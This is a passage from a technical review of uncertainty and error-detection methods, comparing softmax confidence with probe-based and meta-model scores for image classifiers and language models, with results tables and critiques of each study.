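| Softmax response | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.74 (0.72) | 0.74 (0.72) |
| Black-box, logistic | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.79 (0.75) | 0.79 (0.76) |
| Black-box, trees | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.80 (0.77) | 0.80 (0.77) |
| White-box, logistic | 0.88 (0.85) | 0.88 (0.84) | 0.87 (0.83) |
| White-box, trees | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.89 (0.85) | 0.88 (0.84) |

With clean labels, the best white-box model only matches the softmax response. With noisy labels throughout, the softmax response gives a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one in 26% of pairs, compared with 20% for the best black-box model and 12% for the best white-box model.

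Chen and colleagues ranked the inputs by their importance to the tree model to see where the improvement came from. With clean labels, the most important inputs were the last two probes' probabilities for the chosen class and the runner-up. These are close to what the base model's output contains, which is consistent with the lack of improvement on clean labels. When only the base model's labels were noisy, the probabilities for the chosen class at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 also ranked high.

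When both sets of labels were noisy, the important inputs included the last two probes' probabilities for the three classes to which the base model gave the lowest probabilities. Chen and colleagues don't explain this, but it may be because a high probability for such a class shows strong disagreement between the new probes and the base model. Importance rankings are only a rough guide because neighbouring layers have similar outputs and the trees can use one in place of another.

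It is also unclear why the white-box logistic model scored only 0.88 on clean labels, when the black-box logistic model reached 0.91 from the final output. The white-box model could have come close to 0.91 by using only the last probe, so the problem must lie mainly in how training chose the weights, not in what the model could represent. Chen and colleagues tried an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, but found no satisfactory answer.

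The cause might be that the probes and the meta-model were trained on the same 10,000 images. Probes on wide layers can overfit their training images, which would lead the meta-model to give those probes too much weight. The usual remedy in stacking is to fit the probes on some of the images and train the meta-model on their outputs for the rest. But the trees used the same probe outputs without losing accuracy, so the shared training images can't be the whole explanation.

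### A threshold under out-of-domain data

Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold for each score that accepted 70% of the base model's correct answers on CIFAR-10, and kept that threshold when they added the CIFAR-100 images. They used the condition with noisy labels throughout. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures and the base model's accuracy of 77.4%.

| | White-box, trees | Softmax response |
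|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Accepted answers that are right, CIFAR-10 only | 95% | 87% |
| Accepted answers that are right, mixture | 71% | 54% |
| Wrong CIFAR-10 answers accepted | 13% | 36% |
| CIFAR-100 images accepted | 19% | 38% |

The share of accepted answers that were right fell by 24 points for the white-box model and 33 points for the softmax response. Chen and colleagues describe the smaller drop as a form of robustness. The last two rows suggest instead that the white-box model's accuracy falls less because it accepts fewer unfamiliar images and fewer ordinary mistakes. Yet it accepts unfamiliar images about one and a half times as often as ordinary mistakes, while the softmax response accepts the two about equally often. The white-box model's AUROC also falls more (from 0.88 to 0.84) than the softmax response's (from 0.74 to 0.72), although it remains much higher.

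### When inner layers can improve on the output

Suppose the base model's output equals the true class probabilities, so that 70% of the images that get a probability of 0.7 for deer are deer. The model chooses the class with the highest probability, so its chance of being right equals that probability, which is called the softmax response. An inner layer can't improve on this estimate, because the network computes its activations from the same image, and the true probabilities already reflect everything in the image.

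An even weaker condition is enough for ranking. If the softmax response always rises with the true chance of being right, a white-box meta-model cannot improve the AUROC, even when the network is badly overconfident.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, make a similar argument for a label Y that is 0 or 1. Let f* be the function of the input X with the lowest expected cross-entropy. Then f*(x) is the true probability that Y = 1 given x, and

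Y ⊥ X | f*(X)

which means that once we have the output f*(X), the input tells us nothing more about the label. The result has two conditions. The search must cover every possible function (every measurable one, strictly speaking), and the loss must be the average over the whole population, not over a finite training set. No real network meets either condition exactly.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the result can fail if training uses a loss whose best prediction differs from the true probability. They apply this to language models, which learn to predict the next token in many kinds of text. The next-token loss is a form of cross-entropy, so the important difference is that the model predicts how likely a text is to continue with an answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct.

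Their proof shows that inner layers can contain extra information, but not that they do in any particular model. To find out, Liu and colleagues trained meta-models on the same labelled answers with and without access to activations. On a multiple-choice exam, access to activations raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06 in three language models.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) objects more generally that the softmax response depends only on one logit per class and so discards the geometry of the much longer activation vector. The paper calls this a structural bottleneck. But the loss harms the score only if the geometry helps to predict errors, and with clean CIFAR labels it apparently did not.

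### How noisy labels leave room for the probes

Noisy labels don't have to spoil the ranking. In the CIFAR experiment, an image kept its original label with probability 0.7 and otherwise received one of the nine wrong labels, each with probability 0.033. If pₖ is the true probability of class k, the probability that the noisy label is k is

0.7pₖ + 0.033(1 − pₖ) = 0.033 + 0.667pₖ

This rises with pₖ, so a network that learned these probabilities perfectly would choose the same classes as one that learned the clean probabilities, and its softmax response would rank the answers in the same order. But accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.4%, and the AUROC of the softmax response fell from 0.91 to 0.74. These drops must therefore come from an imperfect fit to the noisy data, which leaves room for a meta-model to improve the results.

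Memorisation is a likely cause. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that networks trained on partly wrong labels first learn to predict the true labels, even for mislabelled examples, and later memorise the wrong ones. The paper proves that this happens even in a simple linear model. Correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training, until the model fits them well and the mislabelled ones take over. A network that has memorised some of its 9,000 wrong CIFAR labels could give confident wrong answers to new images that resemble the mislabelled ones.

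*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that some layers of a network trained on noisy labels can predict the true labels much better than its output does. This would explain why the middle layers became important to the meta-model when the base model's labels were noisy.

Earlier layers can memorise too, however. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reset individual layers and retrained each one on clean examples only, with the rest of the network frozen. The networks could still reproduce many of the memorised wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained the necessary information. The memorisation account of Chen and colleagues' result is still plausible, because a layer can contain traces of memorised images and still separate the classes well on new ones. It is untested, though, because they did not measure how much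 their base model had memorised.

### Fresh labels as a rival explanation

The probes also have an advantage over the base model because they are trained on 10,000 labelled images that it has never used. Their success with noisy labels might come from this new data rather than from the inner layers, in which case the meta-model would be comparing a bad classifier with a newer and better one.

The quality of the new labels explains little of the gain. When Chen and colleagues corrupted 30% of those labels too, the white-box AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. The black-box meta-models are also a useful comparison because they learned from the same 10,000 images. In the fully noisy condition, the best of them improved on the softmax response by 0.06, and the white-box model scored another 0.08 higher.

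But a black-box model can't make full use of the new labels, because it receives only ten probabilities per image. A probe on the last hidden layer can use the activations to learn again how to separate the classes. The results lack a comparison with a single new probe on that layer, using its probability for the base model's answer as the confidence score. If this probe reached 0.88, most of the other probes would be unnecessary. The method would still need white-box access, but the result would show that the problem lay in the base model's final step and that the earlier layers added little.

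The new labels could also be used to retrain the network's final layer. If the retrained layer classifies more accurately than the original, an engineer could replace the original and prevent some mistakes instead of only assigning them low confidence. Chen and colleagues did not compare retraining the final layer with training a meta-model.

### Comparisons on clean labels

Later studies mostly confirm that the softmax response is hard to beat at detecting ordinary errors. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2023) compared the softmax response with Chen and colleagues' white-box method on three image datasets with their original labels. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

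| Score | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.967 | 0.921 | 0.868 |
| White-box meta-model | 0.949 | 0.902 | 0.803 |

The white-box model did worse in every case, especially on CIFAR-100, where each probe has 100 outputs instead of ten. The soft-label study also found that black-box meta-models usually did better than white-box ones on its standard image sets, but it cites Chen and colleagues' results as a reason to prefer white-box models when labels are noisy.

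Larger comparisons reached similar conclusions with other scores. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested scores from several research fields on photographs, tissue slides and images from wildlife cameras. Their tests included corrupted images and new classes, and they measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. The softmax response was the best method overall. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), none of the more advanced scores, including those based on inner layers, consistently beat the softmax response across medical datasets.

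The softmax response works well even in models that have their own mechanism for rejecting doubtful cases. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained such models, then got better results by replacing the rejection mechanism with the softmax response. Results for language models are similarly mixed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), for instance, probes on hidden states are competitive with output-based scores but don't consistently beat them.

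Inner layers have a clearer advantage when someone deliberately makes the output misleading. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) estimates class probabilities separately at each of many layers, using clusters of activations instead of linear probes. Its confidence score measures how closely these estimates match the typical pattern for the predicted class. For ordinary errors on CIFAR-100, the score did worse than the softmax response, with an AUROC of 0.83 versus 0.87 in one network and 0.87 versus 0.90 in another.

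Capelli and colleagues then altered images very slightly to make the networks give wrong answers, and the inner layers again helped most when those answers were confident. Two of the attacks produce wrong answers with high confidence. The softmax response detected these little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, while the multi-layer score reached 0.78 to 0.87. Two other attacks stop as soon as the wrong class is slightly ahead, which leaves the softmax response low. It detected these attacks about as well as the multi-layer score did, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96.

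### Too few wrong answers

An accurate base model gives the meta-model few mistakes to learn from. In the soft-label study, one base model correctly classified 95.4% of the test images in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and another correctly classified 90.8% of those in CIFAR-10. With about 10,000 images for training the meta-model, that leaves roughly 460 mistakes for SVHN and 920 for CIFAR-10. A meta-model that always predicts "right" would be correct 95% of the time on SVHN but would never catch an error.

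Accuracy hides this failure, so the study reports sensitivity, the share of right answers that the meta-model accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it flags. It tests two remedies. The first changes the labels. An ordinary label is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, no matter how confident the base model was. An earlier method, ConfidNet, instead predicts the probability that the base model gives to the true class. If the first of three classes is correct, ConfidNet's label is 0.4 for both base model outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0), although the first answer is right and the second is wrong.

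The soft label separates them. If P is the probability that the base model gives to the true class, the label is

c = P for a right answer
c = −(1 − P) for a wrong answer

The two labels in the example are 0.4 and −0.6. When the answer is wrong, some other class has at least as high a probability as the true one, so P can't be more than 0.5. The label for a wrong answer therefore always lies between −1 and −0.5, which leaves a gap between the labels for right and wrong answers.

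The second remedy creates more errors. For each image that the base model classifies correctly, an algorithm searches for a nearly identical image that the model misclassifies. The search succeeded for 97% of the house numbers and all the CIFAR-10 images. This gives the meta-model about as many wrong answers as right ones. The table shows how each remedy changes sensitivity and specificity, compared with ordinary labels and no generated errors.

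| Data and meta-model | Soft labels: sensitivity | Soft labels: specificity | Generated errors: sensitivity | Generated errors: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, black-box | −0.12 | +0.63 | −0.04 | +0.41 |
| House numbers, white-box | −0.15 | +0.84 | −0.08 | +0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | −0.15 | +0.66 | −0.03 | +0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | −0.17 | +0.59 | −0.09 | +0.49 |

The gains in specificity are very large, but most of the gain from soft labels may come from a better threshold. The models with ordinary labels accepted any answer they scored above 0.5. If 95% of the training answers are right, almost every answer will pass. For the soft-label models, *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* chose the threshold on validation data to balance sensitivity and specificity. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold,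 changed by only 0.01 on the house numbers and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. A fair test would also tune the threshold for ordinary labels.

Generated errors probably help for a similar reason: they balance the numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes 0.5 a more sensible threshold. Adding them to soft-label models, whose thresholds were already tuned, raised specificity by at most 0.04. Average precision for detecting errors, which measures how well the score ranks wrong answers below right ones, fell by 0.02 to 0.07 in all eight comparisons. Images that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes may not have much in common with those the base model gets wrong naturally.

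Another way to learn from few errors is to start with the softmax response and learn only a correction to it. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) does this with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similar examples and also estimates its own uncertainty. The correct adjustment brings the softmax response to 1 if the answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong, so a response of 0.9 needs a correction of 0.1 or −0.9. The Gaussian process learns these corrections from the original input and the base model's output probabilities. For an input unlike the training examples, it predicts a correction close to zero, so the score stays close to the softmax response.

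Qiu and Miikkulainen ranked eight scores by AUROC on each of 125 public datasets. Their method had an average rank of 1.65, followed by the softmax response at 2.80. ConfidNet averaged 5.97, and Introspection-Net, a black-box meta-model trained on the base model's logits, averaged 5.71. Both learn a confidence score from scratch. This suggests that a meta-model with little data should start from the softmax response, since a poorly trained replacement can easily be worse.

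### The Dirichlet meta-model

Shen and colleagues avoid the shortage of errors by training their meta-model to predict the image's class, not whether the base model is right. The meta-model can then learn from every labelled image, including those used to train the base model. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities.

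A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter αₖ for each class. The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. With two classes, the parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give each class an average probability of 0.5. But (50, 50) concentrates the distribution near 0.5, which suits an ambiguous image of a familiar kind, while (1, 1) spreads it evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, which suits an image unlike those in the training data. A softmax output would be (0.5, 0.5) for both images.

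The meta-model reads fewer than five layers of the base model. At each one, a small network reduces the activations to one number per class. These networks have ReLUs, so they are not linear probes. A final linear layer combines their outputs into the logarithms of the α values. For an image of class y, training maximises

ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where ψ is the digamma function. The first two terms together are the expected logarithm of the true class's probability. They equal −0.236 for α = (8, 2) and −0.224 for α = (80, 20) when the first class is correct, so they slightly favour the more concentrated distribution. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution in which every α is 1, and the constant λ sets its strength.

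Shen and colleagues used the highest average class probability to detect errors. Its AUROC was 0.974 on MNIST, 0.922 on CIFAR-10 and 0.858 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.967, 0.921 and 0.868 for the softmax response, so it was slightly higher on the first two datasets and slightly lower on the third. The two methods may also have been tested on different sets of mistakes, because Shen and colleagues define the task as detecting errors in the meta-model's own predictions. Jaeger and colleagues warn that such comparisons can favour a model whose errors are easy to detect. A rival method, LULA, did better than both on all three datasets (0.988, 0.945 and 0.875), but it adds units to the base model and trains them with extra unfamiliar images.

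The Dirichlet model's main advantage is detecting unfamiliar images. The next table gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 test images from images in five other datasets, regardless of whether the base model classifies the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The Dirichlet scores use mutual information, which measures how much the possible sets of class probabilities differ.

| Score | House numbers | Clothing | Classrooms | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
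|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.857 |
| Softmax response, retrained last layer | 0.929 | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.901 | 0.931 |
| Chen and colleagues' white-box model | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.964 |
| Dirichlet, last layer only | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Dirichlet, several layers | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

The perfect score on corrupted images is weaker evidence than the scores in the other four columns, where the images come from different collections. Shen and colleagues stopped training when the meta-model was best at separating normal validation images from distorted copies. According to their appendix, they made these copies by methods that included shuffling pixels, blurring and changing the contrast. They used the same three distortions to make the corrupted test set.

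The Dirichlet model did much better with several layers than with the last layer alone. However, the two versions also differ in design, because the last-layer version is a linear classifier and the full version has non-linear networks at each layer. The amount of training data mattered less. Training the full model on a random 10% of the images lowered its AUROC by at most 0.009 on any of the five sets.

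The retrained last layer is close to the comparison missing from the CIFAR experiment with noisy labels. It uses no new images and no earlier layers, but it beats the original softmax response on all five sets, by up to 0.074. It also beats Chen and colleagues' white-box model on the classrooms and Tiny ImageNet. Some of a white-box model's advantage over the softmax response can therefore come from retraining the final step, although this test used unfamiliar images and a base model trained on clean labels.

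## Probe-based uncertainty estimates for language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so each of Chen and colleagues' probes could give a probability for every possible answer. A language model that answers in free text has no such list. Its softmax gives probabilities only for the next token, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model gives these responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the total for Paris is 0.9, but the most likely single response has a probability of 0.4.

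Most researchers therefore skip the class probabilities and train a correctness probe directly. Liu and colleagues define the task as estimating

g(x, y) ≈ E[s(y, y_true) | x, y]

where x is the prompt, y is the model's response, and s is a score from 0 to 1 that compares the response with a reference answer. The score depends only on the text, so the activations don't have to come from the model that wrote the response. For a closed model, Liu and colleagues feed the prompt and response to a second, open model and read its activations instead. They also describe a grey-box version, which uses only the probabilities and entropies of the output tokens.

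The researcher still has to decide what the probe should predict and which token to read. The table lists the main choices.

| Target | Label | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the answer | Share of sampled answers that are right | Last token of the question |
| Semantic entropy | Whether sampled answers differ widely in meaning | End of the question or end of the answer |
| Success before generation | Whether the coming answer will be right | Fixed tokens between question and answer |
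| Correctness after answering | Whether the finished answer is right | End of the answer |

### Whether the model knows the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". With a cross-entropy loss, this is equivalent to a single fractional label of 0.67, like those Miftakhova and Zaytsev used.

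P(IK) comes from an extra output, called a value head, at the last token of the question. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with this head, so the head is not a probe on a frozen model. Fine-tuning may have created some of the information that the head uses.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports training its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. On new questions of the same kinds, P(IK), the model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, had an AUROC of 0.873 for trivia, 0.987 for arithmetic, 0.853 for completing stories and 0.881 for writing Python functions. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

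The label doesn't always measure knowledge. In one example from the paper, the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picked numbers in that range at random would be right about three times in four.

A predictor could also succeed by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The differences were small, so the predictions may depend largely on general difficulty.

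### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A separate language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven are Paris, two are Lyon and one is Rome, it is 0.80. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or 2.30.

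This method needs no access to activations and no answer key, but generating ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator that performs as well with 41% fewer answers on average, which would reduce the ten to about six.

Kossen and colleagues sample multiple answers only during training. For each question, they record the activations for one answer, sample ten more, calculate the entropy of those ten and label it high or low. The threshold minimises the total squared distance between the entropies and their group's average, so entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.6 and 1.8 would be split between 0.2 and 1.6. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from one activation vector, which is all the probe needs in use.

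The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes that read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse than probes that read the end of the answer. Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few different answers, so a probe could score well just by recognising them.

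To check that the probe was tracking uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had not been trained on prompts with such passages, but its predicted probability of high entropy also fell. Without the passages, it was typically about 0.9.

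Entropy doesn't always match correctness. A model that repeats the same misconception ten times has an entropy of zero, and one that names ten different composite numbers has a high entropy although every answer is right. Even so, when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. The average difference in AUROC ranged from −0.020 to 0.028 across six combinations of model and answer length. The entropy probes did better than the correctness probes on unfamiliar tasks.

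### Success before generation

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried to predict a frozen model's success on maths and coding problems from its activations before it wrote anything. They used cross-validation to choose the layer, the strength of the penalty and one of the few fixed tokens that end a chat model's prompt by closing the user's turn and opening the model's.

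Researchers have tried several labels for training these probes. One is whether the model's single most likely answer is right, and another is whether the majority of five sampled answers is right. A third is the success rate, the share of sampled answers that are right. If the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, the success rate is 0.6, but the majority answer will usually be right.

The table shows their results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three settings for how long it reasons. The AUROC figures are averages over three sets of maths problems, and the rank correlations come from a fourth set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the probe ranked the problems exactly by success rate, and 0 would mean that its ranking was unrelated to success rate.

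| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under majority voting | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| MLP probe, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Word frequencies only, AUROC | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe, rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MLP probe, rank correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Longer reasoning makes the model more accurate but makes its success harder to predict. This is probably because more of the outcome depends on text the model has not yet written when the probe reads its activations.

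At the highest setting, the MLP scored 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal is still there but is less linearly separable. Their other results give this little support. The MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe at the medium setting, and its rank correlation fell to 0.11 at the highest. On coding problems at the highest setting, the MLP scored 0.64 and the linear probe 0.69. The 0.76 is also an average over three maths sets, and one of them, AIME 2025, is a school competition with only 30 problems, so a handful of answers could have moved the average noticeably.

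The probes may again be detecting general difficulty. Linear probes on the same models predicted how hard human students had found the problems with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with only 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. However, the success probes predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did, so they also detect something specific to the model.

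Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The model, Ouro, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. Its AUROC for predicting whether the final answer would be right was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

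On another 1,164 puzzles, a baseline that combined token probabilities with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. But question difficulty can't help distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. A language model fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text itself contains much of this signal.

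Kirin also found a fault in earlier versions of the experiment, in which the probe read everything up to the line where the model gives its final answer. In 56% of the usable answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe that reads this text may be checking an answer instead of predicting one.

For code, probing one well-chosen token seems to be enough to estimate whether a program is correct. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) labelled programs by running their tests and reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on the LiveCodeBench problems with a probe on a single token. Selecting tokens dynamically or modelling the whole sequence did not consistently improve the results. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached 0.91 on the same benchmark by probing a small coding model before it had written any code. Much of that score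 may come from recognising kinds of problem, because a classifier given only the problem's word frequencies scored 0.86.

### Stated confidence and sampling

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared the probabilities that five models stated, before and after answering, with estimates from a linear probe on each model's best layer. The table shows how much the probes changed calibration error and AUROC. A negative change in calibration error is an improvement.

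| Questions | When | Change in calibration error | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Before | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| Factual | After | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logic | Before | −0.20 | +0.09 |
| Logic | After | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Maths | Before | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Maths | After | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The probes had an advantage in calibration because they learned from about 1,000 labelled answers per domain, while the stated probabilities received no correction. A monotone correction might remove much of the difference in calibration, but not the difference in AUROC. The confidence that the models stated before answering ranked their answers only slightly better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.56 to 0.61.

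When Goel and colleagues asked models to state their confidence on a fixed scale for the arithmetic problems, the models used only two values, and answers with the high value were wrong about as often as those with the low one.

Kadavath and colleagues proposed another way of asking, in which the prompt gives the model its own answer and the options "True" and "False". The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True". *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared P(True) and semantic entropy with a sparse linear probe, which gives most activations a weight of zero. The probe used activations recorded while the model answered a trivia question and then judged its own answer. The table gives the AUROC.

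| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.771 | 0.744 | 0.815 | 0.827 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.835 | 0.813 |
| Sparse probe | 0.877 | 0.896 | 0.884 | 0.871 |

Dakhmouche and colleagues' probe beat semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.11, although Kossen and colleagues had found sampling-based scores more accurate than probes. The two results are compatible because Kossen and colleagues compared the methods on tasks that were new to the probes. Sampling-based scores need no training, so this didn't affect them. Dakhmouche and colleagues report results for one trivia dataset and presumably trained their probe on questions from it.

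Lee and colleagues report the largest gap between linear probes and scores that need no training. Those scores averaged between 0.50 and 0.66 on their three datasets, including 0.66 for P(True) and 0.64 for stated confidence, while a linear probe reached 0.952. Their models read prepared answers, which puts output-based scores at a disadvantage because the probability a model gives to a sentence it didn't write depends heavily on the wording.

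If several sampled answers are already available, a probe may add little. Kirin found that adding the early probe to a baseline that included agreement among the finished answers did not measurably improve decisions about which questions to leave unanswered. The main advantage of a probe over sampling may therefore be that it takes less compute.

A probe that reads the finished answer still has to wait for it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, this makes the score 2.2 to 2.5 times as expensive as one that needs only the question. The paper tries to get some of the benefit without the wait. It first trains an ordinary correctness probe on activations from after the answer. A second linear model then learns to predict that probe's output, t, from activations before the answer, by minimising

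Σ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)²

where ĉᵢ is its prediction for question i. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models.

| Questions | Ordinary probe, before | Distilled predictor, before | Ordinary probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled predictor closes 53% to 72% of the gap. The paper reports 32% to 66%, perhaps because it calculated the share for each model before averaging. The distilled predictor uses the same activations as the first probe, so the improvement must come from the labels. A graded target such as 0.6 is probably less noisy than a right-or-wrong label on a question the model could easily have answered either way.

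### Four ways to combine layers

All the probes above can use a single layer, but a transformer has dozens. Suppose we want to use five layers with 4,096 activations each. If hₗ is the activation vector at layer l, a separate probe on that layer gives pₗ = σ(wₗ·hₗ + bₗ). The table shows four ways to use all five layers.

| Method | Formula | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Joining activations | σ(w·[h₁; h₂; …; h₅] + b) | 20,481 |
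| Averaging probes | (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅) / 5 | 20,485 |
| Stacking probes | σ(a₀ + a₁p₁ + … + a₅p₅) | 20,491 |
| Attention across layers | σ(u·Σ αₗPhₗ + b), with αₗ = exp(q·Phₗ) / Σ exp(q·Phₘ) | about 525,000 |

Joining places the vectors end to end and fits one probe to the result. This probe can use one layer to cancel irrelevant variation in another, just as the second activation improved the two-activation probe in the earlier worked example. Separate probes can't do this, because each is trained on only one layer.

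Joining has a disadvantage, which is that the probe has to fit 20,480 correlated inputs at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, often with fewer than 100 training examples per label. They used a small model's activations to predict the grades that a much larger model had given to written solutions. To limit the number of inputs, they reduced vectors to 50 principal components. They also ranked the layers by cross-validation, started with the best one, and kept each further layer only if it improved the result.

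The CIFAR meta-model uses stacking, which can learn to give some layers more weight than others, or even a negative weight. Averaging gives every layer the same weight, so it needs no additional training data.

The matrix P first shrinks each activation vector to 128 numbers. Attention then weights the layers, as it weights tokens when pooling them, so the probe can rely on layer 12 for one answer and layer 20 for another. Nearly all the probe's parameters are in P.

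### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues use averaging in a method they call LayerMix. It has three steps:

1. For each layer, fit a logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty (C = 0.001), and measure its AUROC by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Refit a probe on each of these layers using all the training data, and average the five probabilities.

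If the five probes assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to an answer, the final score is their mean, 0.76. The chosen layers are usually next to each other. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, they are layers 17 to 21, each with a cross-validated AUROC above 0.93. Once the activations are available, scoring every layer and training the final probes take about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

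| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Cross-layer attention | 0.928 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

LayerMix improves on the best single layer by only 0.002. Lee and colleagues say its main benefit is that researchers don't need to know the best layer in advance. But LayerMix's first step already ranks the layers, so a researcher could stop there and use the top one. This would at best match the best single layer's score of 0.952.

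Averaging helps most when the probes make different mistakes. If K scores have the same error variance v and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging five probes removes 80% of the variance in their errors if the errors are uncorrelated, but only 8% if their correlation is 0.9. Probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so their correlation is probably closer to 0.9 than to zero. This would also explain why using three or seven layers instead of five changed the AUROC by at most 0.002.

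The comparison with the middle layer is more favourable. Lee and colleagues calculate that the increase from 0.941 to 0.954 would cut false alarms by 15% to 20% if the detector had to catch 90% of hallucinations. But all these figures are for prepared answers. In a small pilot, the mean-shift direction learned from such answers was no better than guessing on answers the model wrote itself.

### Cross-layer attention

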